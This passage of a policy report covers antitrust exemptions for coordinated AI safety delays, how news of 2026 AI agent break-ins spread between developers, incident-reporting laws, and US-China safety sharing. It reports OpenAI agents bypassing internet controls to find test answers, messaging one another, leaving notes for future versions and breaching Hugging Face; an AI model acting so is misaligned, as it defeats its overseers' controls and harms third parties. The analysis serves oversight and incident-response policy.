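The Justice Department could ask a court to stop companies that failed to prove their defence. The court could also stop companies that had acted in good faith if the department showed that their conduct would probably increase AI security risks overall. For example, the department might argue that an agreed pause would let a Chinese developer take the lead.

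### The June amendment and the defence bill

Representative Bob Latta, one of the July bill's sponsors, had proposed an earlier version in June as an amendment to another House bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) also covered coordinated delay, but it gave competition enforcers more power.

| | June amendment | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| What it protects in a coordinated delay | Exchanging information to coordinate the delay | The agreement to delay itself |
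| Who gets advance notice of a delay | Justice Department and FTC | Justice Department |
| Who can seek an injunction | Justice Department and FTC | Justice Department |
| When companies lose their protection from an injunction | When either agency determines that they are acting in bad faith or unreasonably harming competition | When they fail to prove their defence, or the department shows that they would probably increase AI security risks |

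The last difference would matter most in practice. Suppose three developers sincerely believe that their next models are too dangerous and agree to delay them for six months, even though the delay would greatly harm their customers. Under the June amendment, either agency could have ended the exemption by determining that the delay harmed competition unreasonably. Under the July bill, harm to customers would not be enough if the companies proved their defence.

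Senators also tried to add an antitrust exemption to the annual defence policy bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that the senators had secured a narrow exemption in the bill earlier in the year. The effort drew more attention in September, after Amodei asked for a waiver. As of early December, there was no public sign that an exemption had become law or that either chamber had voted on the July bill.

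### Do company lawyers block useful exchanges?

The most specific evidence is Chris Meserole's testimony to Congress. According to Just Security, he said that the Frontier Model Forum's members had to take "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and that antitrust concerns had kept them from discussing how to counter it. This difference fits the law, because a company that describes an attack is sharing technical information, while companies that plan a joint response may be deciding together whom to serve and what to release.

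Just Security also reports that, in off-the-record discussions, employees of leading developers often blame their companies' lawyers. A technical researcher who wants to warn a competitor has to ask for legal review, and busy researchers may not bother. The Institute for Law & AI predicted in 2024 that cautious legal teams would be unlikely to allow significant communication between ordinary employees of different developers. The Just Security article was written by people who helped draft an earlier version of the proposal and advised the bill's sponsors, so it is not a neutral source. Outsiders also can't check what employees said in private.

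Despite lawyers' caution, the Forum's members exchange jailbreaks, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. Felstead, who favours new protection, concedes that most kinds of safety collaboration probably comply with existing law, but says uncertainty deters them. Developers can also cite competition law when their reasons for silence are commercial. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which supports the bill, said in *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), published by Senator Jim Banks's office, that once companies could coordinate without legal risk, "they lose the excuse for staying silent".

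The argument for protecting delays is different because the legal danger is real, not just a matter of uncertainty. Just Security gives the example of a new model that developers want to release only to trusted partners at first, so that Chinese companies can't distil it. If a competitor releases a similar model to everybody, those companies can distil that one instead. Developers might also want to give the government 90 days to examine a model before its release, instead of the 30 days in a voluntary federal scheme. A company that did this alone could lose customers to a faster rival.

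The government could solve the second problem without an exemption by requiring 90 days from every developer, since companies don't break antitrust law by obeying another law. The requirement would also apply to developers that refused to join an agreement. But it would need support in Washington, and a danger might arise before Congress or an agency could act.

### The case against an exemption

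Antitrust officials from both parties have been sceptical. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," Ferguson said in September, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. He meant that rules that are expensive to follow could keep new companies out, while an exemption let established ones cooperate. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that he doubted the sincerity of companies asking for both. Lina Khan, who led the FTC under President Biden, argued that existing laws dealt with dangerous products and contained no exception for AI.

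Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division in the same period, argued that legitimate cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. He also said that companies can make safe products without coordinating. His first point is strongest for sharing jailbreaks and threat indicators. The second is less convincing when a flaw affects several models, since a company can't fix a flaw it doesn't know about.

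PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that some smaller technology companies share the concern about incumbents. A coordinated delay could let the leading developers agree to stop competing while they are ahead, and small companies that depend on their models would have to wait for better ones. The bill's supporters reply that it would protect any company, including those outside the Frontier Model Forum, which have fewer ways to share warnings and less money for lawyers. This is a good answer on information sharing but a weaker one on delays, because the companies with the most advanced models would decide whether to hold them back.

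The two sides are often discussing different things. The sponsors' summary presents the bill mainly as a defence against Chinese copying and doesn't mention coordinated delay by name. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. A law that only let companies exchange threat information would meet most of the objections, and the evidence from Meserole and the companies' employees mainly supports allowing that exchange. Letting competitors agree on delays is a separate decision, with a larger possible benefit and a much larger risk of abuse.

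### Waiting for guidance

Most of the experts who answered the Chamber of Commerce in November opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another preferred guidance because agencies can change it more easily than Congress can change a statute. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller likewise argues that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests.

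The Justice Department was considering guidance in September. Stanley Woodward, who was running its antitrust division, cited the 2014 cybersecurity statement as a possible model and said any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting". His position was temporary, since President Trump had in July nominated Adam Candeub to lead the division, as Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) notes. The panel was still asking for guidance in mid-November, and by early December there was no public sign that either agency had issued any.

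A new statement modelled on the 2014 one could quickly settle the easiest cases by telling company lawyers that engineers may send competitors jailbreaks, account indicators and descriptions of faulty tests without a separate review each time. Unreleased capability results would need more detailed rules, perhaps on which employees may see them. Courts might find the guidance persuasive but wouldn't have to follow it, and subscribers could still sue over a release date or a pause.

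## How did news of the 2026 AI agent incidents reach other developers?

Other developers learned of the incidents mainly from public posts. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI announced that its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during an internal test of their hacking ability. In response, Anthropic searched its own test records and by July 24 had found that its models had also entered real organisations' systems.

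The two companies' incidents had different causes. OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet and looked for the answers to their test. Anthropic had told its models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error in tests involving an outside company, Irregular, had left them connected. Anthropic considered this closer to an "operational failure" than to a problem with the models' aims, according to Hamit (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*.

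### Two timelines

Most of the dates for Hugging Face come from OpenAI's August 26 technical report. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* adds that Hugging Face had already gone to law enforcement when it announced the break-in. The dates for Anthropic come from Hamit's article.

| | OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Anthropic's misconfigured tests |
|---|---|---|
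| Event | July 11–13 | The earliest of three incidents was in April |
| Discovery | Hugging Face by July 16; OpenAI found the link to its agents on July 20 | July 24 |
| Notice to those affected | July 20 | July 27, though Anthropic was still trying to reach one organisation on July 30 |
| Notice to authorities | By Hugging Face, no later than July 16 | Hamit mentions none |
| Publication | July 16, with the attacker unknown; July 21, with OpenAI named | July 30 |
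| Who made it public | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Anthropic |

OpenAI and Anthropic acted fairly quickly once they knew what had happened. OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day and the public a day later. Anthropic took three days to notify those affected and six to publish. Most of the delay came before discovery. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the intrusion to connect it to its own agents. Anthropic took 12 to 16 weeks to find its earliest incident, depending on when in April it happened.

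Accounts of the first contact between OpenAI and Hugging Face differ slightly. Satter, Seetharaman and Cai reported for Reuters, in *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, that the two companies first discussed the hack around July 20, after Hugging Face had called the FBI. OpenAI's report mentions that the company messaged Hugging Face on July 17, as a customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Both accounts can be right, because OpenAI did not yet know on July 17 that its agents were responsible.

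Other developers had problems similar to Anthropic's. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in the weeks after the attack, Meta also said its models had hacked real systems during testing. Cases at Meta and Google also involved Irregular. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes the summer's pattern as "three breaches, three labs, one vendor". Anthropic's later, much larger search brought its total to four incidents, all in tests built by Irregular.

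### Warning signs inside OpenAI

OpenAI had evidence of unusual behaviour before July. On about May 26, 56 days before the public announcement, an internal team noticed agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet when they were not allowed to. On June 27 a security alert led staff to a hacking test in which agents were again using a shared program in ways nobody had intended. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

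On July 5 OpenAI discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of that program, which the company JFrog had developed. OpenAI took the program offline and reported the software flaw to JFrog on July 6. It restarted its hacking tests on July 7, and the intrusion at Hugging Face began on July 11.

JFrog, the software supplier, got a private warning 15 days before rival developers read about the agents. OpenAI followed the usual practice for a software flaw, which is to tell whoever can fix it. Developers have no comparable practice for unexpected behaviour by their own agents, and who should be told is less obvious. Although rivals could not have fixed JFrog's program, they could have checked whether their own agents were doing the same thing.

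The warning also did not spread within OpenAI. According to the technical report, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not understand the significance of the agents' messages at the time. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. An agreement with competitors would not have helped unless someone at OpenAI had first recognised that there was something to report.

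Outsiders have examined these earlier signs less closely than the attack. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to analyse only the events of July 7 to 13, so the account of May and June comes mostly from OpenAI. Satter and colleagues had already reported some of it in July, including notes that an agent had apparently left for future versions of itself. They could not establish whether those notes were connected to the attack.

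### Could an earlier warning have prevented anything?

Anthropic found its incidents within three days of OpenAI's announcement, which is the best evidence that a warning would have been useful. If OpenAI had told Anthropic on June 27 that agents in a hacking test were behaving dangerously, and Anthropic had reacted just as fast, it would have discovered its own problem by June 30, more than three weeks earlier than it did. A warning on May 26 would have led to the discovery eight weeks earlier. Either warning would have come too late for the April incident, but it could have prevented any that happened after Anthropic would have checked its tests.

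The warning would not have needed much detail. OpenAI's first post was short and preliminary, and it described a different failure from Anthropic's, but it mattered because it gave Anthropic a reason to look. A developer could have sent the same message privately without explaining how its agents had got out, and so without helping anyone repeat the attack.

However, Anthropic might have reacted more slowly to a private message about odd behaviour than to worldwide news of a break-in. On June 27 OpenAI's own staff did not think the behaviour was serious enough to stop a test. A competitor reading their description could easily have reached the same conclusion.

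Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that neither it nor Irregular knew about the configuration error until late July, so neither could have warned Meta or Google in April. Anthropic would have needed better monitoring of its tests to notice the error in time to share it, and it has since promised to improve that monitoring.

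If Anthropic had caught the April incident immediately, Irregular would have been the natural choice to warn other developers. A configuration error at a shared supplier can affect every client, and the supplier can check all its tests without telling one client what another is building. How much a warning would have prevented depends on when the Meta and Google tests took place.

### No public sign of a private warning

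There is no public sign that OpenAI warned another developer privately before July 21, or that Anthropic did so before July 30. The Frontier Model Forum, to which both belong, has not said whether anyone used its channel for these incidents, and it might not disclose such use.

The companies' behaviour suggests that they relied on publication. Anthropic says OpenAI's public disclosure prompted its review. When it published its findings, it urged other AI developers to do similar reviews, which would have been less necessary if they had all already known. OpenAI promised a technical report "for everyone" after its review. Three days after the first announcement, according to Fortune, executives at other AI companies were publicly asking OpenAI for more details. This is weak evidence, since some of those executives may run companies outside the Forum, and members could have received a few facts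 and wanted more.

Irregular could also have alerted its other clients after Anthropic notified it on July 27, but it is not publicly known whether it did or whether its contracts allowed it to. METR later became another possible link, because it examined OpenAI's incident and then signed an agreement to investigate Anthropic's. Anthropic gave it access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. METR began the Anthropic investigation only after both companies had publicly disclosed their incidents, so it could compare the incidents but not provide an early warning.

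When Hugging Face published its notice on July 16, it did not know who had attacked it. On July 20 OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords and other credentials among the files its agents had left, and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack and had seen one of OpenAI's machine names in its own investigation, so the two companies could match their evidence. Without the public notice, OpenAI might have taken longer to realise that its agents had done more than collect some passwords.

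### What reporting laws require

Developers also have legal duties to report some incidents. California's SB 53 has imposed such duties since January 2026. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and a voluntary code of practice sets out how. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Congress has not passed, would add a third set of rules.

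| | California's SB 53, as enacted | EU code of practice | FRONTIER Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main triggers | Death or injury from a loss of control or from tampering with model weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Death; serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment; disruption of critical infrastructure; a serious cybersecurity breach | Any loss of control; unauthorised access to weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer |
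| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days for a first report, with 5 for a cybersecurity breach | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Recipient | State Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an authority such as the police | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | An Under Secretary of Commerce, plus state attorneys general who opt in; for imminent danger, law enforcement |
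| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records requests | The AI Act's confidentiality rules | Only staff who need to know |
| What rivals learn | An anonymised yearly summary, from 2027 | Nothing routinely | At most, anonymised totals in a yearly report to Congress and the president, from 2028 |

SB 53 probably did not clearly require a report about the Hugging Face incident. Its clause on loss of control applies only if someone is hurt, and nobody was. The clause on deception doesn't require an injury, but the deception must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and the clause excludes tests designed to produce the deceptive behaviour. OpenAI had designed its test to produce hacking, not deception, so lawyers could argue about whether the exclusion applied.

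The EU code fits better because it specifically mentions cyberattacks. Its five-day period starts when a company becomes aware that its model was involved, which would have been July 25 for OpenAI and July 29 for Anthropic. It is still uncertain whether the code applies to these cases. A research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the Hugging Face attack, and the EU's duties are aimed at models on the market. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling, also took part.

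The FRONTIER Act would cover more incidents than SB 53 because it drops the requirement of death or injury. Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident, starting when they have enough facts to reasonably believe that it has occurred. If the bill had been in force and both events counted as a loss of control, OpenAI's report would have been due by July 23 and Anthropic's by July 27. But the bill does not define "loss of control", so Anthropic could have argued that its event did not count because its models did what the test asked and people had set the test up wrongly.

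Starting the reporting period earlier would have made a bigger difference. If OpenAI had treated what it found on July 5 as a loss of control, the bill would have required a report by July 8, three days before the intrusion at Hugging Face began. An official who received it might have asked why OpenAI had restarted the tests on July 7. But the report would have gone to the Commerce Department, which the bill's reporting section would not have required to alert Anthropic.

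OpenAI's July 21 post and the following week's updates (OpenAI, 2026) described notices to Hugging Face, the software's maker and the owners of other services where its agents had used accounts. They mentioned no report to an authority, but such reports are confidential, so OpenAI may have filed one. Some officials acted on the public news. Stan (2026) reported in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* on August 4 that 15 state attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve all its records of the incident, including the notes its agent had left.

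SB 53 also requires developers to report to California before anything goes wrong, through quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*). The EU code calls for information on how developers use models internally, but neither it nor SB 53 specifies exactly what to disclose. Charnock and colleagues suggest details that would have been relevant in June, such as how long agents work without supervision and how the company has tested its monitoring. They would give the sensitive parts to regulators and trusted outsiders and publish only summaries, so rivals would learn little from these disclosures either.

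Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23. In September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that the bill was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. According to co-sponsor Lori Trahan's office, the bill would replace state laws on frontier safety with federal rules. Companies that broke its reporting rules could face penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation.

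### The 2024 proposal for early warnings

Reports made only after harm occurs cannot prevent the first accident. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, a 2024 paper by Joe O'Brien and co-authors, proposed a system that would respond to evidence that a model can do something dangerous, whether or not anyone has been hurt.

The system has three roles. A finder, such as a developer or outside tester, discovers the ability and reports it, voluntarily or because a law requires it. A coordinator would check the evidence, decide which reports matter and pass those to defenders, meaning the government agencies and private organisations that can study the danger or prepare for it. The aim is to give defenders as much time as possible before the ability becomes widespread.

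OpenAI could have reported what it saw on June 27 as evidence that its agents could cooperate and attack the systems around them. A coordinator that had received similar reports from two developers might have noticed a pattern that neither could see alone. It could then have told all developers who run hacking tests that they should check their controls. Such an arrangement would go further than the reporting laws, under which companies report to an official who usually doesn't pass the information on.

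The proposal relies on the finder to recognise what it has found, which OpenAI's incident team did not do in June. Attackers could also steal the reports, and a government that read them early could restrict a model. The clearing house that Barton-Cooper and Gleave proposed for jailbreaks carries the same two risks. A private coordinator would reduce the risk of government restriction, but it could not force anyone to report.

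### Reporting duties and voluntary sharing

The Frontier Model Forum warned in May, two months before the attack, that companies will share less information if sharing triggers a duty to report. It added that if definitions are loose, officials could receive too many trivial reports and companies would interpret the definitions differently.

Only six of the roughly 141,000 test runs in Anthropic's review involved a break-in. If a rule had required a report on every run that looked odd, and even 1% of them had, officials would have received about 1,400 reports, nearly all of them unimportant.

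Voluntary disclosure seems to have come late, and a company has little incentive to volunteer information that will embarrass it. The Forum recommends voluntary channels for near misses and early signs, which is what OpenAI discovered in May and June. The Forum's agreement had by then been in force for more than a year, but there is no public sign that other developers heard anything until Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked.

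A legal duty to report would have made someone at OpenAI responsible for deciding whether the events of June 27 or July 5 had to be reported, with a penalty for deciding carelessly. It might not have solved the problem, because staff who saw no reason to stop a test might also have seen no reason to file a report.

The Forum also objected to deadlines that assume a company has already worked out what went wrong. The summer's events partly support this objection. OpenAI published its technical report on August 26, 37 days after it found the link to Hugging Face, and a week after its first post it was still adding facts about other accounts its agents had used. But that first post, though incomplete, prompted Anthropic's review. A short early notice followed by a full report would warn other developers quickly and still give the company time to investigate, and the FRONTIER Act would let developers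 amend their first submission.

Nobody has measured whether reporting duties reduce sharing among AI developers. The nuclear industry's experience suggests that the two can coexist, since INPO's members keep sharing even though it ensures the regulator learns of unreported breaches. Aviation encourages candour by protecting people who report their own mistakes, and AI law could similarly promise that a company will not be punished on the basis of a near miss it shares with competitors. Actual intrusions into other people's systems are rare and easy to define, so a strict duty to report them should do little to discourage sharing. For rivals to benefit, the law would also have to require whoever receives the report to send other developers a short warning within a few days, omitting the company's name and the method.

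## Can developers in rival countries share safety knowledge?

In the early 1960s the United States told the Soviet Union about the permissive action link (PAL), a lock that prevents unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon by keeping it from arming until somebody enters the right code. American engineers developed it partly because many US weapons in Europe sat at allied bases with only a few American guards. President Kennedy ordered locks for those weapons in June 1962, and that December the Pentagon's chief lawyer, John McNaughton, described them in a public speech.

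An early permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock on a nuclear weapon, interrupted the wiring that arms the weapon. A four-digit code has 10,000 possibilities, so a thief who tried one every ten seconds would try them all in about 28 hours. Later locks had longer codes and disabled the weapon after several wrong tries. Engineers also put them deep inside the warhead so that nobody could simply wire around them. Anyone can explain the basic idea in a sentence, but designing a later lock requires detailed knowledge of the warhead it protects.

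The United States had a selfish reason to share the idea. A missile launched by a rogue Soviet officer would have killed as many Americans as one launched on Moscow's orders, and the United States might have retaliated before learning that the launch was unauthorized.

There were also reasons to refuse, since explaining a lock can reveal how a warhead works. The recipient might also use the added safety to take more risks, as in the safety-performance tradeoff. For example, a country that stores its warheads apart from its missiles for fear of theft could, with good locks, keep its weapons assembled and ready to fire. The recipient may refuse too, as the New York Times reported in 2007 that Pakistan feared American locks would contain a hidden switch for disabling its weapons.

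### Ding's four cases

In *Keep your enemies safer*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024) asked why the United States shared nuclear safety and security technology with some countries and not others. Earlier explanations focused on the political drawbacks of helping a rival and the risk of spreading weapons technology. Ding argued that the complexity of the technology also matters. A country can pass on a basic device by describing it, but a complex one depends on tacit knowledge, which engineers gain by practice and can't fully write down. To teach it without giving away weapon secrets, specialists from both countries have to work together long enough to trust one another.

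| Case | Technology | What the United States did | Contact between weapons experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–1963 | Basic | Shared the idea | Little, and little was necessary |
| China, 1990–1999 | Complex | Withheld it | Began late and soon ended |
| Pakistan, 1998–2003 | Complex | Withheld it | Very little |
| Russia, 1994–2007 | Complex | Shared it | Close |

Directors of the American and Russian weapons laboratories visited each other in early 1992, just after the Soviet Union collapsed. Their scientists were already running unclassified experiments together when the two governments signed an agreement on warhead safety and security in December 1994. The American and Chinese laboratories began similar exchanges only in the mid-1990s, and these ended after a congressional committee accused China in 1999 of stealing American warhead designs. In *A Personal Perspective of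 U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026), Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos laboratory, recalls a very unequal partnership with China, which came late to nuclear science, power and safety and was eager to learn from the United States, the leader in all three.

The Soviet case supports Ding's argument best. The Cuban missile crisis took place in October 1962, two months before McNaughton's speech, so friendly relations can't explain the sharing. The other three cases are harder to interpret, because politics and contact changed together. Russia in 1994 was on good terms with Washington and already had advanced warheads, so the United States had less to lose by helping it. Pakistan had only just tested its first weapons. The cases are also better evidence of when sharing happens than of how much good it does. The Soviet Union later fitted its own locks,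 but it is hard to say how much the American description helped.

Contact between experts can also lapse. China and the United States opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016. Strategic competition has since derailed official cooperation on nuclear security, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that organises talks between the two countries' experts. But experts still met at the centre in July 2026.

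### Which areas of AI safety are safer to share

In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) asked a similar question about AI and identified four risks. Joint safety research could make AI more capable everywhere, as RLHF did. It could help one rival more than the other, which matters most to the country in the lead. It could expose secrets unrelated to AI. For example, to estimate how badly an AI cyberattack could damage a power grid, researchers might need to know the grid's weak points. Finally, a partner could use the project to cause harm, perhaps by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

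They then compared four areas of research against these risks.

| Area | Example | Why sharing can be fairly safe | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking how much computing power a training run used | It confirms claims that a country has already made | Inspectors see security systems, or a partner plants a flaw that lets it fake compliance |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | It writes down what both sides already know | A country pushes for standards that favour its own companies |
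| Infrastructure | Shared computers or testing software | General testing software reveals few secrets | A partner uses the computers to build something harmful |
| Evaluations | Testing whether a model can carry out cyberattacks | Tests measure a model and do not improve it directly | The test reveals sensitive knowledge or ways to get more out of a model |

Bucknall and colleagues judged verification and protocols easier to cooperate on than infrastructure and evaluations, though they did not advise against cooperation in any of the four areas. They ranked the areas by danger and expressly set aside the benefits of cooperation, which limits the ranking's use as a guide to what is worth sharing. Protocols are safe to share largely because they contain nothing new, so a developer learns little from them.

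### An incident definition and a weapons test

The summer's break-ins are a test case for the protocols category. Suppose American and Chinese experts agree that an AI incident includes any case in which an AI agent enters a computer system without its owner's permission. That definition would cover both OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's misconfigured tests, even though neither injured anyone. Neither country would have to reveal a secret to agree on it.

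Using the definition would carry slightly more risk. A notice that agents in hacking tests had reached real systems would give a Chinese developer a reason to check its own tests, much as OpenAI's post did for Anthropic. The Chinese government would also learn something about what American agents can do, though less if the notice left out the victim and the method. The negotiators might have more trouble with politics than with secrecy. For example, the US government might want the definition to include distillation, and the Chinese government would probably object.

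A joint test of whether models can help someone make a dangerous pathogen would be much harder to share safely. Useful questions would focus on the steps where untrained people usually fail, and a list of those steps would help anyone planning an attack. To find out the most a model could do, the testers would also exchange elicitation techniques, which are ways of getting better answers out of it. One early technique, telling a model to "think step by step", improved performance on many tasks, and some developers later built it into their reasoning models' standing instructions. Even the score could help a government that wanted a model with this ability, by showing whether its efforts were succeeding.

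Some of the risk in sharing tests is avoidable. Bucknall and colleagues cite early demonstrations of secure systems that test a model while keeping the questions private, and note that tests of less sensitive behaviour, such as giving false or biased answers, need not reveal anything about weapons. The subject of the work can matter more than its category. A joint test of factual accuracy in English and Mandarin would be safer than a detailed protocol for protecting military AI, even though evaluations as a category rank below protocols in suitability for cooperation.

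### Joint tests and Chinese safety work

Allied governments already test models together. An international network of national AI safety institutes, launched in November 2024, ran its first joint exercise on Llama 3.1, whose weights Meta had published. Each institute could run the model itself, so no company had to give foreign officials special access. The institutes used software from Britain and Singapore to test the model's academic knowledge, its tendency to invent facts and its performance in several languages. A 2025 exercise tested AI agents on topics including fraud, leaks of personal information and cybersecurity. These tests show that governments can agree on methods, but they aren't evidence that rivals can, because China doesn't belong to the network.

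Researchers in rival countries cooperate more than their governments do. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese AI researchers write more papers together than researchers from any other two countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the main source of foreign co-authors for Americans, though most American safety papers have no foreign co-author.

Chinese developers have also made safety promises. Zhipu, now called Z.AI, signed the international Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024. That December, 17 Chinese companies signed separate voluntary commitments drawn up by a research institute under China's industry ministry. Making the same kind of promise gives Chinese and American companies some common language, but signing doesn't show whether a company keeps its promise, and the signatories don't have to exchange findings.

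Publications carry more information. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework for managing severe risks. DeepSeek's paper on R1, published in *Nature* that September, included safety tests. American developers can read this work without permission and can run Chinese models whose weights are public. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's models this way in September 2025. It reported that agents built on them were far more likely than agents built on American models to follow an attacker's hidden instructions. Although the report criticised a foreign competitor, DeepSeek could also use the findings to fix its models.

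### The incident channel between Washington and Beijing

US and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. A new series of talks on AI began in September 2026 as part of trade talks in the United States. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called it the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism.

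After Xi visited Washington later that month, both governments announced a continuing dialogue and a direct channel for reporting AI incidents. Their statements were nearly identical except for the name of the technology, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence". The White House promised the next exchange "by November" and China's State Council "in November", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). When a reporter asked whether the dialogue was enough for global governance of AI, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the United Nations should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

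On November 10, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the countries were still setting up the incident channel. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes him as expecting them also to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". By Ding's reasoning, setting up the channel should be easier than exchanging testing practices. An urgent warning can be a short message between strangers, but testing an advanced model well depends on know-how that experts teach by working together.

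Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement from the talks included this agreement (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). In China's account, Xi called more broadly for both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Trump spoke of "joint guardrails". More than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the military agreement would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

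It is unclear whether the separate dialogue session due by November took place or whether the governments counted the Shenzhen meeting as the exchange. Neither the public statements nor Bessent's remarks show that the incident channel has opened. The leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

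Even a working channel would connect governments rather than developers. If an OpenAI engineer found a fault that also affected Moonshot's agents, the warning would reach Moonshot only if OpenAI told an American official, that official chose to tell Beijing, and an official there chose to tell Moonshot. Any of them could stop the warning or use it for something else first. The September announcement did not define what counts as an incident or commit either government to passing warnings on to its companies.

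### Export controls, copying and verification

American export rules can cover technical information as well as goods, so a developer may need legal advice or a licence before emailing a Chinese competitor about a flaw. The rules generally don't cover published information, so, as with the H5N1 papers, it can be easier to tell everyone than to tell only the people who need to know. A developer could publish a general warning, but it would be unwise to publish a working jailbreak in order to inform a single competitor such as Moonshot.

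Chip controls affect sharing less directly, by adding to distrust. On November 16 the Commerce Department announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that exporters need licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the recipient is headquartered in the United States. The rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington went ahead.

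Accusations of adversarial distillation make contact between developers even harder. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models by sending large numbers of prompts. If Moonshot tested Claude the same way, its requests would look much like the distillation that Anthropic tries to block. Anthropic also doesn't sell Claude in China. The two companies would need special accounts and limits on what Moonshot could keep, and Anthropic would need some trust that Moonshot would respect those limits. American developers can test open-weight Chinese models without an agreement, so they have less to gain from mutual testing.

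Both countries would also want to check that the other was keeping its promises. Suppose they agree to declare every training run that uses more than 10²⁶ calculations. If an advanced chip can do 10¹⁵ calculations a second and works at 40% of that rate on average, 100,000 chips would reach the limit in about 30 days:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 10²⁶

An inspector who counted the chips would know that the data centre could have carried out such a run. To find out whether it did, the inspector would also need trustworthy records of what the chips were doing and some assurance that there wasn't a second data centre. China might refuse even the count, because it would show how well American export controls were working. Bucknall and colleagues say secure hardware for measuring chip use is still at an early stage, and suggest spot checks of chip shipments as a backup.

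The Cold War offers some encouragement. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare ways of verifying a treaty. The Open Skies Treaty later let countries fly over one another's territory with sensors whose type and resolution they had agreed on in advance. Each side could learn what it needed to know while limiting what else the other side saw. Bucknall and colleagues propose something similar for AI, with verification tools whose code is public and rewards for anyone who finds a hidden flaw. But software is much harder to observe than nuclear explosions and military bases. If a developer doesn't disclose that an agent escaped from a test, an inspector may have nothing to observe.

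### Helping a rival or preventing its accidents

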